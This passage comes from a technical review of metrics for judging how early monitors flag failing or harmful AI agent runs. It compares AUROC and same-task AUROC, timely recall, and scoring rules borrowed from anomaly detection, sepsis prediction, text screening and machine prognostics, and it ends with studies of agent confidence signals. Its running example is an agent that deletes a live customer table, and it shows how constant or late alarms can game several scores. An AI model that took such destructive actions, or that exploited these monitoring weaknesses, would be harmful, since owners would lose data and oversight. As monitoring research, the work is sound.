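
Correcting the forecasts afterwards didn't solve this. Fitting one adjustment to all the checkpoints together lowered TC-ECE on HotpotQA from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but the late overconfidence hardly changed. With Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, the same kind of correction brought TC-ECE to 0.000 by giving nearly every checkpoint the same forecast. The forecasts were then perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC was 0.498, so an alarm based on them would have been no better than chance.

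### Recognizing a hard task at step 0

A detector can also appear to warn early because it responds to the task and not to the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bugs in the web framework Django. The same agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing the first in nine attempts and the second in one. Suppose that, before the agent acts, a detector assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first bug and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 among attempts at the same bug, because those attempts all have the same score.

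Timely recall has the same weakness. If all ten failures were harmful and the detector raised an alarm at step 0 of every attempt at the second bug, timely recall would be 90% and the false-alarm rate only 10%. Yet the alarms wouldn't show which of those attempts would fail.

To separate the two abilities, the researchers split the usual AUROC into

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{different}}.$$

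$A_{\text{same}}$ covers pairs of one failure and one success by the same agent on the same task, $A_{\text{different}}$ covers all other failure-success pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs that $A_{\text{same}}$ covers. In the paper's main datasets, $w$ was never more than 0.00068. If a detector went from guessing to perfectly separating an agent's failures from its successes on the same task, its pooled AUROC would therefore rise by at most about 0.0003.

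The largest dataset had about 80,000 runs by coding agents built on three Llama 3 models. The researchers trained a detector on the first few turns of each run and compared it with a score based only on how often the agent had failed the task.

| What the score uses | Pooled AUROC | Same-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
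| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate on the task, nothing from the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

After five turns, the detector was only slightly better than chance at telling which attempt at the same task would fail, as measured by same-task AUROC, although its pooled AUROC already made it look fairly useful. With a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, same-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

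The researchers found this weakness in EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure early, as well as in their own detector. Before the agent had acted, EarlyEval's pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72, even though its same-task AUROC could only be 0.50. After five steps, its same-task AUROC was still between 0.45 and 0.52.

Some evaluations also leak the length of the run by testing a detector at a point such as 25% of the way through. That point can't be identified while an agent is working, because nobody knows when it will finish. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.63 at that point but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that gave it a similar amount to read. Using the final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

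*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found a similar pattern with more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Seven models each attempted the same 500 software problems once. After 20 steps, detectors that read the run had an AUROC of 0.62–0.63. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the problem reached 0.92. Here too, 99.66% of the pairs compared different problems.

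The same-problem comparisons are between different models, so a detector can score well by recognizing the weaker model. The model's name alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, while the detectors scored 0.60–0.61. When the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, the detectors ranked the pair correctly only 42% of the time. Adding the detectors' information from the run to the problem's difficulty and the model's name made no measurable difference.

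There may still be something to detect. In a smaller set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 42% of the variation in results to differences between attempts by the same model at the same problem. Some of that variation may be luck that no early signal could reveal. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that failures were easier to detect later in a run, and easier to detect in weaker agents than in stronger ones. Across 17 models, same-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

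They then simulated stopping suspicious runs after five turns, with a fixed computing budget. This helped the agent solve more tasks only once the detector's same-task AUROC reached about 0.84–0.93, while real detectors at that stage scored 0.50–0.55. The requirement is so high partly because a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. An unnecessary pause before a deletion does much less harm, so a weaker signal might be good enough there, but neither study tested that.

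## How do other fields measure warning time?

Timely recall gives an alarm full credit or none. Most measures from other fields use a sliding scale that gives more credit to earlier alarms and often some credit to alarms raised after the event. That suits harm that builds up gradually, or an event whose exact time nobody knows, but it doesn't suit the deletion of a table. Fusion research is an exception because it usually counts late alarms as misses.

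In the customer-records run, if stopping the agent takes one step, the alarm at step 7 comes early enough to save the table, but the alarm at step 9 comes too late to prevent anything. A measure suited to agents should therefore score the two alarms very differently.

### Sliding credit within a window

Streaming anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in live data, such as the load on a server or the temperature of a machine. Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, argued that precision and recall don't suit this work because they ignore time. Their Numenta Anomaly Benchmark has 58 data files, most with hand-labeled anomalies, and a window of time around each label. The first detection inside a window earns

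$$\sigma(y) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{5y}} - 1,$$

where $y$ is −1 at the start of the window and 0 at the end. A detection at the start earns 0.99 and one at the end earns nothing. Further detections in the same window don't count. The final score is scaled so that a silent detector gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

Each window is centred on the anomaly, so half of it comes afterwards. A detection at the anomaly scores 0.85, and one halfway between the anomaly and the end of the window still scores 0.55.

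The benchmark sets the window to 10% of the file's length, divided by the number of anomalies. On a 12-step run with one deletion, that is about one step. If the window instead runs from step 5 to step 11, the alarm at step 7 scores 0.93 and the useless alarm at step 9 scores 0.68.

Scoring warnings also requires choosing a penalty for each type of error, in addition to the window. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) lists the benchmark's three sets of weights. In the standard set, the penalty is 1 for a missed anomaly and at most 0.11 for a false alarm. One of the other sets doubles the penalty for false alarms, and the other doubles the penalty for misses.

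Because the score penalizes false alarms so lightly, it is easy to exploit on short runs. Suppose the deletion comes at about step 8 in every harmful run in a test set. A detector that raised one alarm at step 5 of every run, whatever the agent was doing, would score nearly 2 points more on each harmful run than a detector that never raised one, and 0.11 less on each healthy run. It would score higher overall as long as more than about 5% of the runs were harmful.

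In Lavin and Ahmad's test, a detector that produced random values scored 16.8, a detector from Twitter scored 47.1, and Numenta's scored 64.7. The random detector scored above zero partly because the benchmark tunes each detector's threshold to maximize its score on the same data.

*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 22 measures could distinguish real detectors from random guessing. The Numenta score, which people use to compare detectors, did worst. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.297 for real detectors and 0.293 for random ones, and it tended to fall as the quality of the predictions rose. The paper's version of the score uses windows as long as the labeled anomaly instead of the 10% rule, which may partly explain the poor result.

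The same study describes a stricter measure, which counts an anomaly as caught only if an alarm comes within the anomaly's first $k$ steps. This deadline is measured from the start of the anomaly, not from the harm. In the customer-records run, the mistake comes at step 3 and the last useful alarm at step 7, so $k$ should be 5. If another agent made its mistake at step 3 and deleted the table at step 5, the same $k$ would accept an alarm at step 7, two steps after the deletion.

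### Scoring an alarm that stays on

An anomaly can last for some time, and an alarm may cover only part of it. Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, extended precision and recall to such cases. Their recall for one anomalous range of $n$ steps is

$$\text{Recall} = \alpha E + (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\,\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{flagged}} \delta(i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta(i)}.$$

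$E$ is 1 if the alarm overlaps the range and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to $E$. The factor $\gamma$ is 1 for a single continuous alarm and typically $1/x$ for $x$ separate ones. The function $\delta(i)$ weights each position in the range. To favour early detection, Tatbul and colleagues use $\delta(i) = n - i + 1$, so the first step in a ten-step range counts ten times as much as the last.

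Someone also has to decide where the range begins and ends. If it runs from the agent's mistake at step 3 to the end of the run at step 12, the ten weights, from 10 down to 1, add up to 55. With $\alpha = 0$, an alarm that stays on from step 7 covers weights 6 to 1 and scores 21/55, or 0.38. An alarm that stays on from step 9 scores 10/55, or 0.18. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 raises these scores to 0.69 and 0.59, because any alarm that overlaps the range then gets half the credit.

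The score can depend more on how long an alarm lasts than on when it sounds. An alarm that sounded only at step 7 would score 6/55, or 0.11, which is less than the late alarm scores by staying on until the run ends. Yet one signal at step 7 is enough to save the table, and if it stopped the agent, most of the remaining range would never occur. An alarm that is always on has a recall of 1 whatever the weights, so only precision or a separate false-alarm rate can show that it doesn't discriminate.

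Tatbul and colleagues recommend the opposite weighting, with more credit for the later part of the range, when the response is irreversible, as in firing a missile, because it is then better to wait until the anomaly is certain. With an agent, the dangerous action is irreversible, but the response is usually a pause, which is easy to undo. By their reasoning, early weighting suits a pause, and late weighting perhaps suits a response that discards the whole run.

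### The sepsis curve

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. In 2019, the PhysioNet Challenge, an annual competition in medical data analysis, asked teams to predict sepsis from intensive-care records. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the scoring. Each algorithm made a yes-or-no prediction for every hour of a patient's stay, and each prediction earned or lost points depending on the hour.

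For a patient who develops sepsis, let $h$ be the number of hours after onset, so that negative values come before it. The competition's scoring code gives a positive prediction

$$U_{\text{alarm}}(h) = \begin{cases} (h+12)/6 & \text{from } {-12} \text{ to } {-6} \\ (3-h)/9 & \text{from } {-6} \text{ to } 3 \end{cases}$$

and charges a negative prediction

$$U_{\text{silence}}(h) = -\frac{2(h+6)}{9} \quad \text{from } {-6} \text{ to } 3.$$

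The reward for a positive prediction peaks at 1 point six hours before onset and falls to zero three hours after it. By then, each hour without a positive prediction loses 2 points. A positive prediction more than 12 hours before onset loses 0.05 points, and so does each hour of false alarm for a patient who never develops sepsis. The total is scaled so that never predicting sepsis scores 0 and the best possible predictions score 1.

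The peak is misleading, because the normalized score depends on how much better an alarm does than no alarm. From six hours before onset, the difference between the two formulas is $(15+h)/9$. This rises from 1 at six hours before onset to 1.67 at onset and 2 at three hours after, so an hour of alarm adds the most to the score three hours after sepsis begins. An algorithm that flagged every case exactly at onset and never raised a false alarm would score about 0.42, even though it gave no advance warning.

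This is defensible in a hospital, where treatment can still help after onset. Reyna and colleagues cite a study of septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, in which each hour's delay was associated with a 3.6% to 9.9% increase in mortality. The time of onset is also uncertain. Reyna and colleagues defined it as the earlier of organ failure and clinical suspicion of infection, and dated the suspicion by when staff gave antibiotics or took blood cultures. A sharp cutoff would be hard to justify when the onset time depends partly on the staff's own actions. A database log, by contrast, usually records when a deletion ran.

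The penalties also rely on sepsis being rare. If every patient stays 40 hours, a constant alarm loses 2 points for each healthy patient but scores about 16 points more than silence for each patient with sepsis, assuming that the stay includes the whole scoring period and the other hours come before it. Constant alarms therefore beat silence once more than about 11% of patients develop sepsis. If half did, a constant alarm would score 0.82 out of 1. Many agent benchmarks have failure rates that high, so borrowing the curve without resetting its penalties could reward an alarm that never turns off.

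The competition shows how much timing can change a ranking. Among the 88 teams with a scored entry, the rank correlation between AUROC and the utility score was about 0.8 in the two hospital systems that had supplied training data, but only 0.05 in the third system, which was new to the teams.

### Counting events in intensive care

*Development of continuous warning system for timely prediction of septic shock* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) keeps the time window but drops the curve. Its system can raise an alarm every hour, and an alarm counts as timely if it comes in the eight hours before shock begins. *Target event recall* is the share of shock events with at least one timely alarm. *True alarm rate* is the number of timely alarms divided by the total number of timely and false alarms. Alarms during a continuing shock count as neither timely nor false, since the patient is still in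 danger.

The system caught 94% of shock events, with four false alarms for every true one. Reporting both numbers prevents the simplest ways of inflating the score. A constant alarm would catch every event but have a very low true alarm rate, and alarms days in advance count as false. The window runs up to the onset of shock, so an alarm that leaves no time for treatment can still count. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested narrower windows.

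Target event recall is the closest measure here to timely recall. The main difference is its eight-hour limit on early alarms. An agent's owner may not need such a limit, because an early alarm about a real danger does no harm if the pause is short. However, the limit prevents alarms at the first step of a long run from counting as catches.

For many other warning systems, the reported measure is an average lead time. Kim and colleagues list a septic-shock system with a median of 28.2 hours, counting any alarm before the shock. These averages usually include only detected cases, so a better detector can look worse. Suppose a detector catches two of ten deletions, each six steps in advance. If an improved version also catches the other eight, each one step in advance, the average lead time drops from six steps to two. Yet if responding takes one step, the improved detector prevents all ten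 deletions instead of two.

### Counting from the first message

In text screening, a program reads a person's posts one at a time and decides whether they show signs of a condition such as depression. There is no event to count back from, so the *early risk detection error*, or ERDE, counts forward from the first post. Losada and Crestani introduced it in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use* (2016). A correct alarm after $k$ posts costs

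$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{k - o}},$$

where $o$ is the number of posts at which the cost reaches one half. A missed case costs 1, correct silence costs nothing, and a false alarm costs a fixed amount, usually the share of positive cases in the collection. ERDE is the average cost per person, so lower is better.

The choice of $o$ largely determines the result. Two common settings are 5 and 50. If each step of the customer-records run counts as a post, a setting of 5 gives a penalty of 0.88 for the alarm at step 7 and 0.98 for the one at step 9, so both are rated nearly as bad as no alarm. With a setting of 50, both penalties are almost zero. Setting $o$ to 8, the step of the deletion, gives penalties of 0.27 and 0.73. This separates the two alarms, but it requires knowing when the agent will delete something, which differs from run to run.

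ERDE can also give a better score to a program that flags everyone than to one that flags no one. If 10% of people are positive, the penalty for a false alarm is 0.1. With $o = 5$, flagging everyone after the first post gives an average penalty of about 0.092, compared with 0.1 for flagging no one. If half the people are positive, the average penalties are 0.26 and 0.5. With these weights, flagging everyone immediately scores better than flagging no one at almost any share of positive cases.

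### Predicting how much time is left

In predictive maintenance, engineers estimate when a machine will fail. The *remaining useful life* of a bearing or an engine is the time until it is no longer fit for use, and a detector updates its estimate of that time as new measurements arrive. Saxena, Celaya and colleagues developed several ways to judge such estimates in a NASA aviation-safety project and proposed them in *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*.

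The *prognostic horizon* is the time between the first sufficiently accurate prediction and the actual end of life:

$$PH = t_{\text{EoL}} - t_i.$$

Here $t_i$ is the first time at which the predicted remaining life is within $\alpha\, t_{\text{EoL}}$ of the true value. This margin stays the same width throughout. The *alpha-lambda test* is stricter and gives a yes or no at one chosen moment,

$$t_\lambda = t_P + \lambda\,(t_{\text{EoL}} - t_P),$$

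where $t_P$ is the time of the first prediction. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the detector passes if its estimate is within 10% of the true remaining life halfway between the first prediction and the failure. The margin shrinks as the failure approaches.

A user has to choose $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and, for probabilistic predictions, $\beta$, the minimum probability that must fall within the margin. Saxena and colleagues give an example in which, without $\beta$, two algorithms that perform almost equally well get very different horizons because the central estimate of one falls just outside the margin. *On Applying the Prognostic Performance Metrics* also reports shortcomings that appeared when researchers applied these measures to real systems, and adds probability distributions to the evaluation.

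In the customer-records run, remaining life corresponds to the number of steps until the deletion. Here are invented predictions for a real detector and for a "stopped clock" that always predicts three steps.

| Step | True steps left | Detector | Stopped clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With $\alpha = 0.15$, the margin for the prognostic horizon is 0.15 × 8, or 1.2 steps. Both sets of predictions first fall within that margin at step 4, so both have a horizon of four steps. For the alpha-lambda test with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the halfway point is step 5. The detector fails because its prediction of four is more than 20% too high. The stopped clock passes because its prediction of three is correct. The clock does at least as well as the detector on both measures, even though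 only the detector's predictions clearly use information from the run. Testing many runs, at several values of $\lambda$, would show that the clock's predictions don't track the time remaining.

Saxena and colleagues define the *end of useful predictions* as the point after which updating the estimate is futile, because no corrective action is possible in the time left. This term is more useful for agents than either score, and is essentially the deadline $L - r$. The prognostic horizon doesn't take it into account, so a horizon of two steps is positive even if the response takes three. Users have to compare the horizon with the response time themselves.

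### Why late predictions cost more

If a prediction of remaining life is too short, someone replaces a part early. If it is too long, the part may fail in use. The best-known score for this comes from a 2008 contest on simulated aircraft engines, whose data Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, generated. Let $d$ be the predicted remaining life minus the true one, in operating cycles. In its usual form, the cost for each engine is

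$$s = \begin{cases} e^{-d/13} - 1 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (predicted failure too early)} \\ e^{d/10} - 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \text{ (predicted failure too late)} \end{cases}$$

and the total is the sum over all engines. A prediction ten cycles too early costs 1.16 and one ten cycles too late costs 1.72.

The penalty grows exponentially with the error, so a few bad predictions can dominate the total. One engine with a prediction 52 cycles too late adds 180 to the score, which is more than the combined penalty for 100 engines with predictions ten cycles too late. The penalty also doesn't depend on how much life the engine has left. An error of ten cycles is penalized the same with 150 cycles to go as with ten, although only the second is likely to cause an accident.

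On an agent's timescale, the asymmetry between late and early penalties almost disappears. The penalty is 0.11 for predicting the deletion one step too late and 0.08 for predicting it one step too early, yet the table is likely to be lost only if the prediction is late. Both constants would have to be replaced, and a smooth curve would have to be very steep to make one step decisive.

Researchers have used the contest score more than the measures designed to replace such scores. Ramasso and Saxena's *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* covers 40 publications that used the simulated engine data. Ten used the contest score, two used the prognostic horizon, and two used the alpha-lambda test. One reason was that researchers could compare their results with published results from the competition only by using the contest score.

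### The same two alarms on five scales

The table shows each measure's score for the two alarms in the customer-records run, where 1 is best. The Numenta window runs from step 5 to step 11. For the sepsis curve, one step stands for one hour and the deletion for onset. The ERDE row shows one minus the penalty, with $o = 8$.

| Measure | Alarm from step 7 | Alarm from step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Numenta reward | 0.93 | 0.68 |
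| Range-based recall, early weighting | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Sepsis utility | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| ERDE | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Timely for the deletion, one-step response | 1 | 0 |

All the measures rank the alarms correctly, but the first four still give credit to an alarm that comes after the table is gone. Over many runs, late alarms can earn more credit than timely ones. With the Numenta reward, a detector that raised the alarm at step 9 in all 100 runs would score 68 points and save no tables. One that raised it at step 7 in 60 runs and missed the other 40 would save 60 tables but score 56 points, or 16 after the penalty for misses.

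An evaluator who wants to keep a sliding scale can cut it off at the deadline. If $g$ is any reward that depends on how early the alarm comes, the credit becomes

$$\text{credit} = \begin{cases} g(L - r - a) & \text{if } a + r \le L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $g = 1$, this is timely recall. A rising $g$ makes sense only if extra time helps, for instance because a reviewer decides better with ten minutes than with two.

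Smooth rewards are reasonable in some cases. Lavin and Ahmad use one partly so that small labeling errors don't change the score much, and the start of an agent's mistake is often about as hard to date as the onset of sepsis. If an agent does its damage file by file, the credit for a warning could fall as the share of files already lost grows. These reasons don't apply to a single deletion, which is easy to date and does all its damage at once.

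### What doesn't carry over to agents

Hospital records in the sepsis competition came in one-hour intervals, but an agent's steps vary in length. It may read a file in one second and then spend 40 minutes running tests, so a lead of two steps could mean a few seconds or more than an hour. If a person has to respond, the lead time should be in minutes. For a blocking check, the order of the steps matters more than the time between them.

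Another problem is that a 10% window grows with the length of the run. It covers about one step of a 12-step run but 40 steps of a 400-step run. An alarm 15 steps before a deletion could therefore fall inside the window in the 400-step run, but could not occur in the 12-step run. The halfway point in the alpha-lambda test is also known only after the failure.

Maintenance measures also depend on a failure occurring. Saxena and colleagues designed theirs for machines run until failure, and they assume that a separate system has already identified the fault correctly. Most agent runs contain no harmful deletion, so the time remaining until one is undefined. The detector must therefore determine whether a harmful deletion will occur before estimating when. Neither the prognostic horizon nor the contest score measures false alarms on healthy runs.

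Machine wear usually gets worse over time, which makes later predictions easier. But an agent can recover on its own, as many did in *Failure as a Process*, and its risk can jump in a single step, such as when it opens the wrong table. A curve fitted to gradual wear could miss the jump or predict a failure that the agent is about to avoid.

The largest difference is that the harmful event is the agent's own action. An agent has to propose a deletion before the application runs it, whereas a bearing failure has no such step. A blocking check that raises its alarm at step 8, on the deletion itself, therefore saves the whole table. The sepsis curve would give an alarm at that step a reward of only 0.33.

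Waiting until then can even help, because the table the agent is trying to delete is known at step 8, whereas a check at step 3 would have to predict what the agent might do later. If the application can hold the action, a measure that gives a higher score for every extra step of warning may therefore favour alarms based on less information.

The analogy with machines works better when a task goes wrong slowly, as in most of the failed runs that Shen and colleagues studied. There is no single action to pause, and an early alarm is valuable, as in maintenance, because each step of delay may leave less to save.

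Agents share what Saxena and colleagues call the paradox of prognostics. Ignoring a predicted failure risks letting it happen, but repairing the machine prevents anyone from finding out whether the prediction was right. If an owner stops an agent at step 7, they can't learn from any log whether it would have deleted the live table at step 8. A blocking check avoids part of this problem because the proposed deletion is already on record, and someone can examine it without running it.

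## How early does an agent's uncertainty reveal failure?

On research tasks, an agent's uncertainty predicts failure poorly until the run is almost over. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard questions by searching the web. At the final step, the models' stated confidence predicted failure with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60.

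*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports much earlier warnings on customer-service tasks, where its score flagged up to 97% of failed runs within the first fifth of the run. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a signal that barely separates failures from successes can still flag most failures early.

### Eleven points along a research run

Li and colleagues used 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, and 289 from its Chinese counterpart. They also used 157 text-only, expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per run. Runs averaged about 32 steps on BrowseComp, 21 on the Chinese version and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam.

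At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated four more signals from the token probabilities. In each run of at least 11 steps, they chose 11 evenly spaced points and tested how well the signal up to each point ranked failures above successes. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
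|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

Even 90% of the way through, every signal's mean AUROC was below 0.70.

The next table shows what this means for an alarm that fires when stated confidence is below a threshold. The false-alarm rates are approximate and were calculated from the published precision and recall and the average failure rate of 62%.

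| When | Threshold | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 62% | 68% | about 48% |
| Halfway | 90% | 96% | 64% | about 88% |
| End | 80% | 46% | 95% | about 4% |
| End | 90% | 76% | 88% | about 17% |

Halfway through, the lower threshold would have interrupted almost half of the runs that went on to succeed. Its precision is 68%, only slightly better than the 62% expected from flagging runs at random.

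The agents were badly overconfident. Their stated confidence at the halfway point averaged 77%, but their success rate was 31%. Correcting this overconfidence without changing the order of the scores would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain the result either. The main prompt asked how likely the next action was to find relevant information, not how likely the agent was to succeed. When the researchers asked one model for its chance of reaching the correct answer, its confidence was still a weak predictor early on, and its predictive value rose sharply near the end.

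Li and colleagues trained two forms of logistic regression and a decision-tree model on all five signals, and none beat stated confidence alone at any point. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. All five signals mostly measure doubt about what the agent is doing at that moment. If that doubt has little to do with how the run ends, a weighted mixture of the signals will also predict the outcome poorly.

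### Path switching

Li and colleagues' explanation is *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search and tries another. One BrowseComp question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. It switched to the Nobel Prize clue at 60%, then combined the two clues at 55%. The combined search found the right name, and the agent finished at 95%. An alarm triggered by confidence below 60% would have interrupted that search.

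To count switches, the researchers looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". This method found about 76% of the switches that human labelers identified in 200 runs, with almost no false positives. It detected at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch. In the five steps before it, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 for every model and set of questions. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both more switching and less informative confidence, so the researchers also split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by difficulty.

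| Questions | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| Medium | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| Easy | 0.567 | 0.766 |

Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole rise, but being closer to the end might. Confidence becomes more informative near the end anyway, and the point five steps after the last switch is six steps closer to the final answer than the point one step before it. A stronger test would compare runs with and without a recent switch at the same distance from the end.

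Even if the explanation is right, a live alarm can't use it directly, because nobody knows whether a switch was the last one until the run is over.

### Reflecting midway or restarting at the end

Li and colleagues also compared two existing ways of acting on low confidence. AUQ checks confidence at every step. If confidence falls below 80%, the agent stops to reflect and replan until it recovers or the steps run out. BrowseConf-Neg checks confidence only after the final answer. If it is below 90%, the agent starts again with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total.

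Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, counting all reflection and retries. This held for both models on all three question sets, and accuracy kept rising with each extra attempt.

This is good evidence for restarting at the end of a research task, but weaker evidence against acting midway, because the two methods differ in what they do as well as when they do it. Only the restarted agent learns that a particular answer was probably wrong, and the researchers didn't test a restart midway. Shen and colleagues found that abandoning a coding run partway through did help when they knew where to do it. The difficulty on research tasks may be that confidence doesn't identify the right moment.

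### TRACER's earlier alarms

Tayebati and colleagues tested three older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, on τ²-bench. Their score, TRACER, takes the largest of four weighted numbers at each step:

- *Surprisal* measures how improbable the content words were to the model that wrote them.
- *Repetition* is high when the agent's message closely resembles a recent one in both meaning and wording.
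- *Tool mismatch* is the difference in meaning between a tool call and its result.
- *User mismatch* is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

Of the four signals, only surprisal measures uncertainty in the usual sense. The other three can rise when an agent is confident but stuck in a loop or not addressing what the user said.

The score for a run combines its worst steps:

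$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,\text{TM}_k + w\,\max_t r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the risk at step $t$, $\text{TM}_k$ is the average risk over the riskiest fraction $k$ of steps, and $w$ sets how much the single riskiest step counts. Suppose a ten-step run has risks of 0.9 and 0.5 at two steps and 0.1 at the other eight. With $k = 0.2$ and $w = 0.5$, the score is 0.8, while a plain average would be 0.22. The score emphasizes the riskiest steps because one bad episode can ruin a conversation that otherwise goes well.

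TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across nine combinations of model and domain, and was higher than that of every rival signal in all nine. To measure timing, the researchers set a threshold for each signal and recorded when each failed run first crossed it. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and compare TRACER with the strongest rival, semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning.

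| Domain | Failures TRACER flagged in the first 20% | Failures semantic entropy flagged in the first 20% | TRACER's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 68.0% | 56.0% | 0.735 |
| Retail | 97.3% | 66.2% | 0.673 |
| Telecom | 97.4% | 82.1% | 0.691 |

With the two Gemini models, TRACER's median detection typically came 3.3% to 12.5% of the way through a failed run, while rival signals often came at 25% to 60%.

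### Early for failures, or early for everything?

The timing figures cover only failed runs, and Tayebati and colleagues give no false-alarm rate at these thresholds.

The AUROC allows a rough estimate of the missing rate. Every flagged failure scores higher than every success that wasn't flagged. If the threshold flags 97.3% of failures and a share $F$ of successes, then

$$\text{AUROC} \ge 0.973\,(1 - F).$$

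For retail, with an AUROC of 0.673, $F$ must be at least about 31% and could be much higher. The bound is approximate because the AUROC uses the blended score of the finished run, which may differ from the score that crossed the threshold. TRACER flagged the most failures early in the two domains where its AUROC was lower, a pattern that a permissive threshold would produce.

Stated confidence would also appear to give early warning if measured by the same method. Halfway through the research runs, a 90% threshold had already flagged 96% of failures, but also about 88% of successes. The largest reason the studies differ is therefore probably how each one computes detection.

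Run length may also contribute. In a 30-step run, the first step is 3.3% of the way through. An alarm that early can hardly be a response to a mistake, though it could reflect a difficult request. Both studies also measure progress as a share of the run's final length, which isn't known while the agent is still running.

The type of task matters too. Li and colleagues tested three of their models on Terminal-Bench, where commands can change files and earlier actions limit later ones.

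| Model | Research, halfway | Terminal, halfway | Research, end | Terminal, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.717 | 0.852 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.781 | 0.851 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.655 | 0.855 | 0.851 |

Confidence was more informative midway through the terminal tasks for all three models. Li and colleagues connect this to path switching, which they detected in 50% of terminal runs and 87% of BrowseComp runs. But they detected it in only 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, where confidence was also weak midway. Switching therefore can't be the only cause, unless the longer runs on that benchmark switched far more than the rest.

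An agent's confidence can also be uninformative when its actions change the state of the world. Customer-service agents change bookings and orders, yet *From Sequence to Structure* reports that Qwen3.5-27B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.485 on τ²-bench's airline tasks and 0.523 on its retail tasks. Both figures measure how well confidence from the whole run predicted failure, so waiting until the end didn't help.

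The probability of the generated text did even worse, with AUROCs of 0.205 and 0.301. An AUROC of 0.205 is far below chance, although the paper describes such figures as close to guessing. When a failed run was paired with a successful one, the failed run looked more certain about four times out of five, so reversing the score would have given an AUROC of about 0.80. I wouldn't build an alarm on the reversed signal, because the same signal and model had an AUROC of 0.547 on τ²-bench as a whole in the paper's main results.

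Signals based on behaviour may predict failure better than stated confidence early in a run. Li and colleagues had another model look for patterns such as repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. Halfway through the runs, this method had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for stated confidence. TRACER's measures of repetition and mismatch could help for the same reason, even if its detection times exaggerate the benefit.

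### Carrying doubt forward

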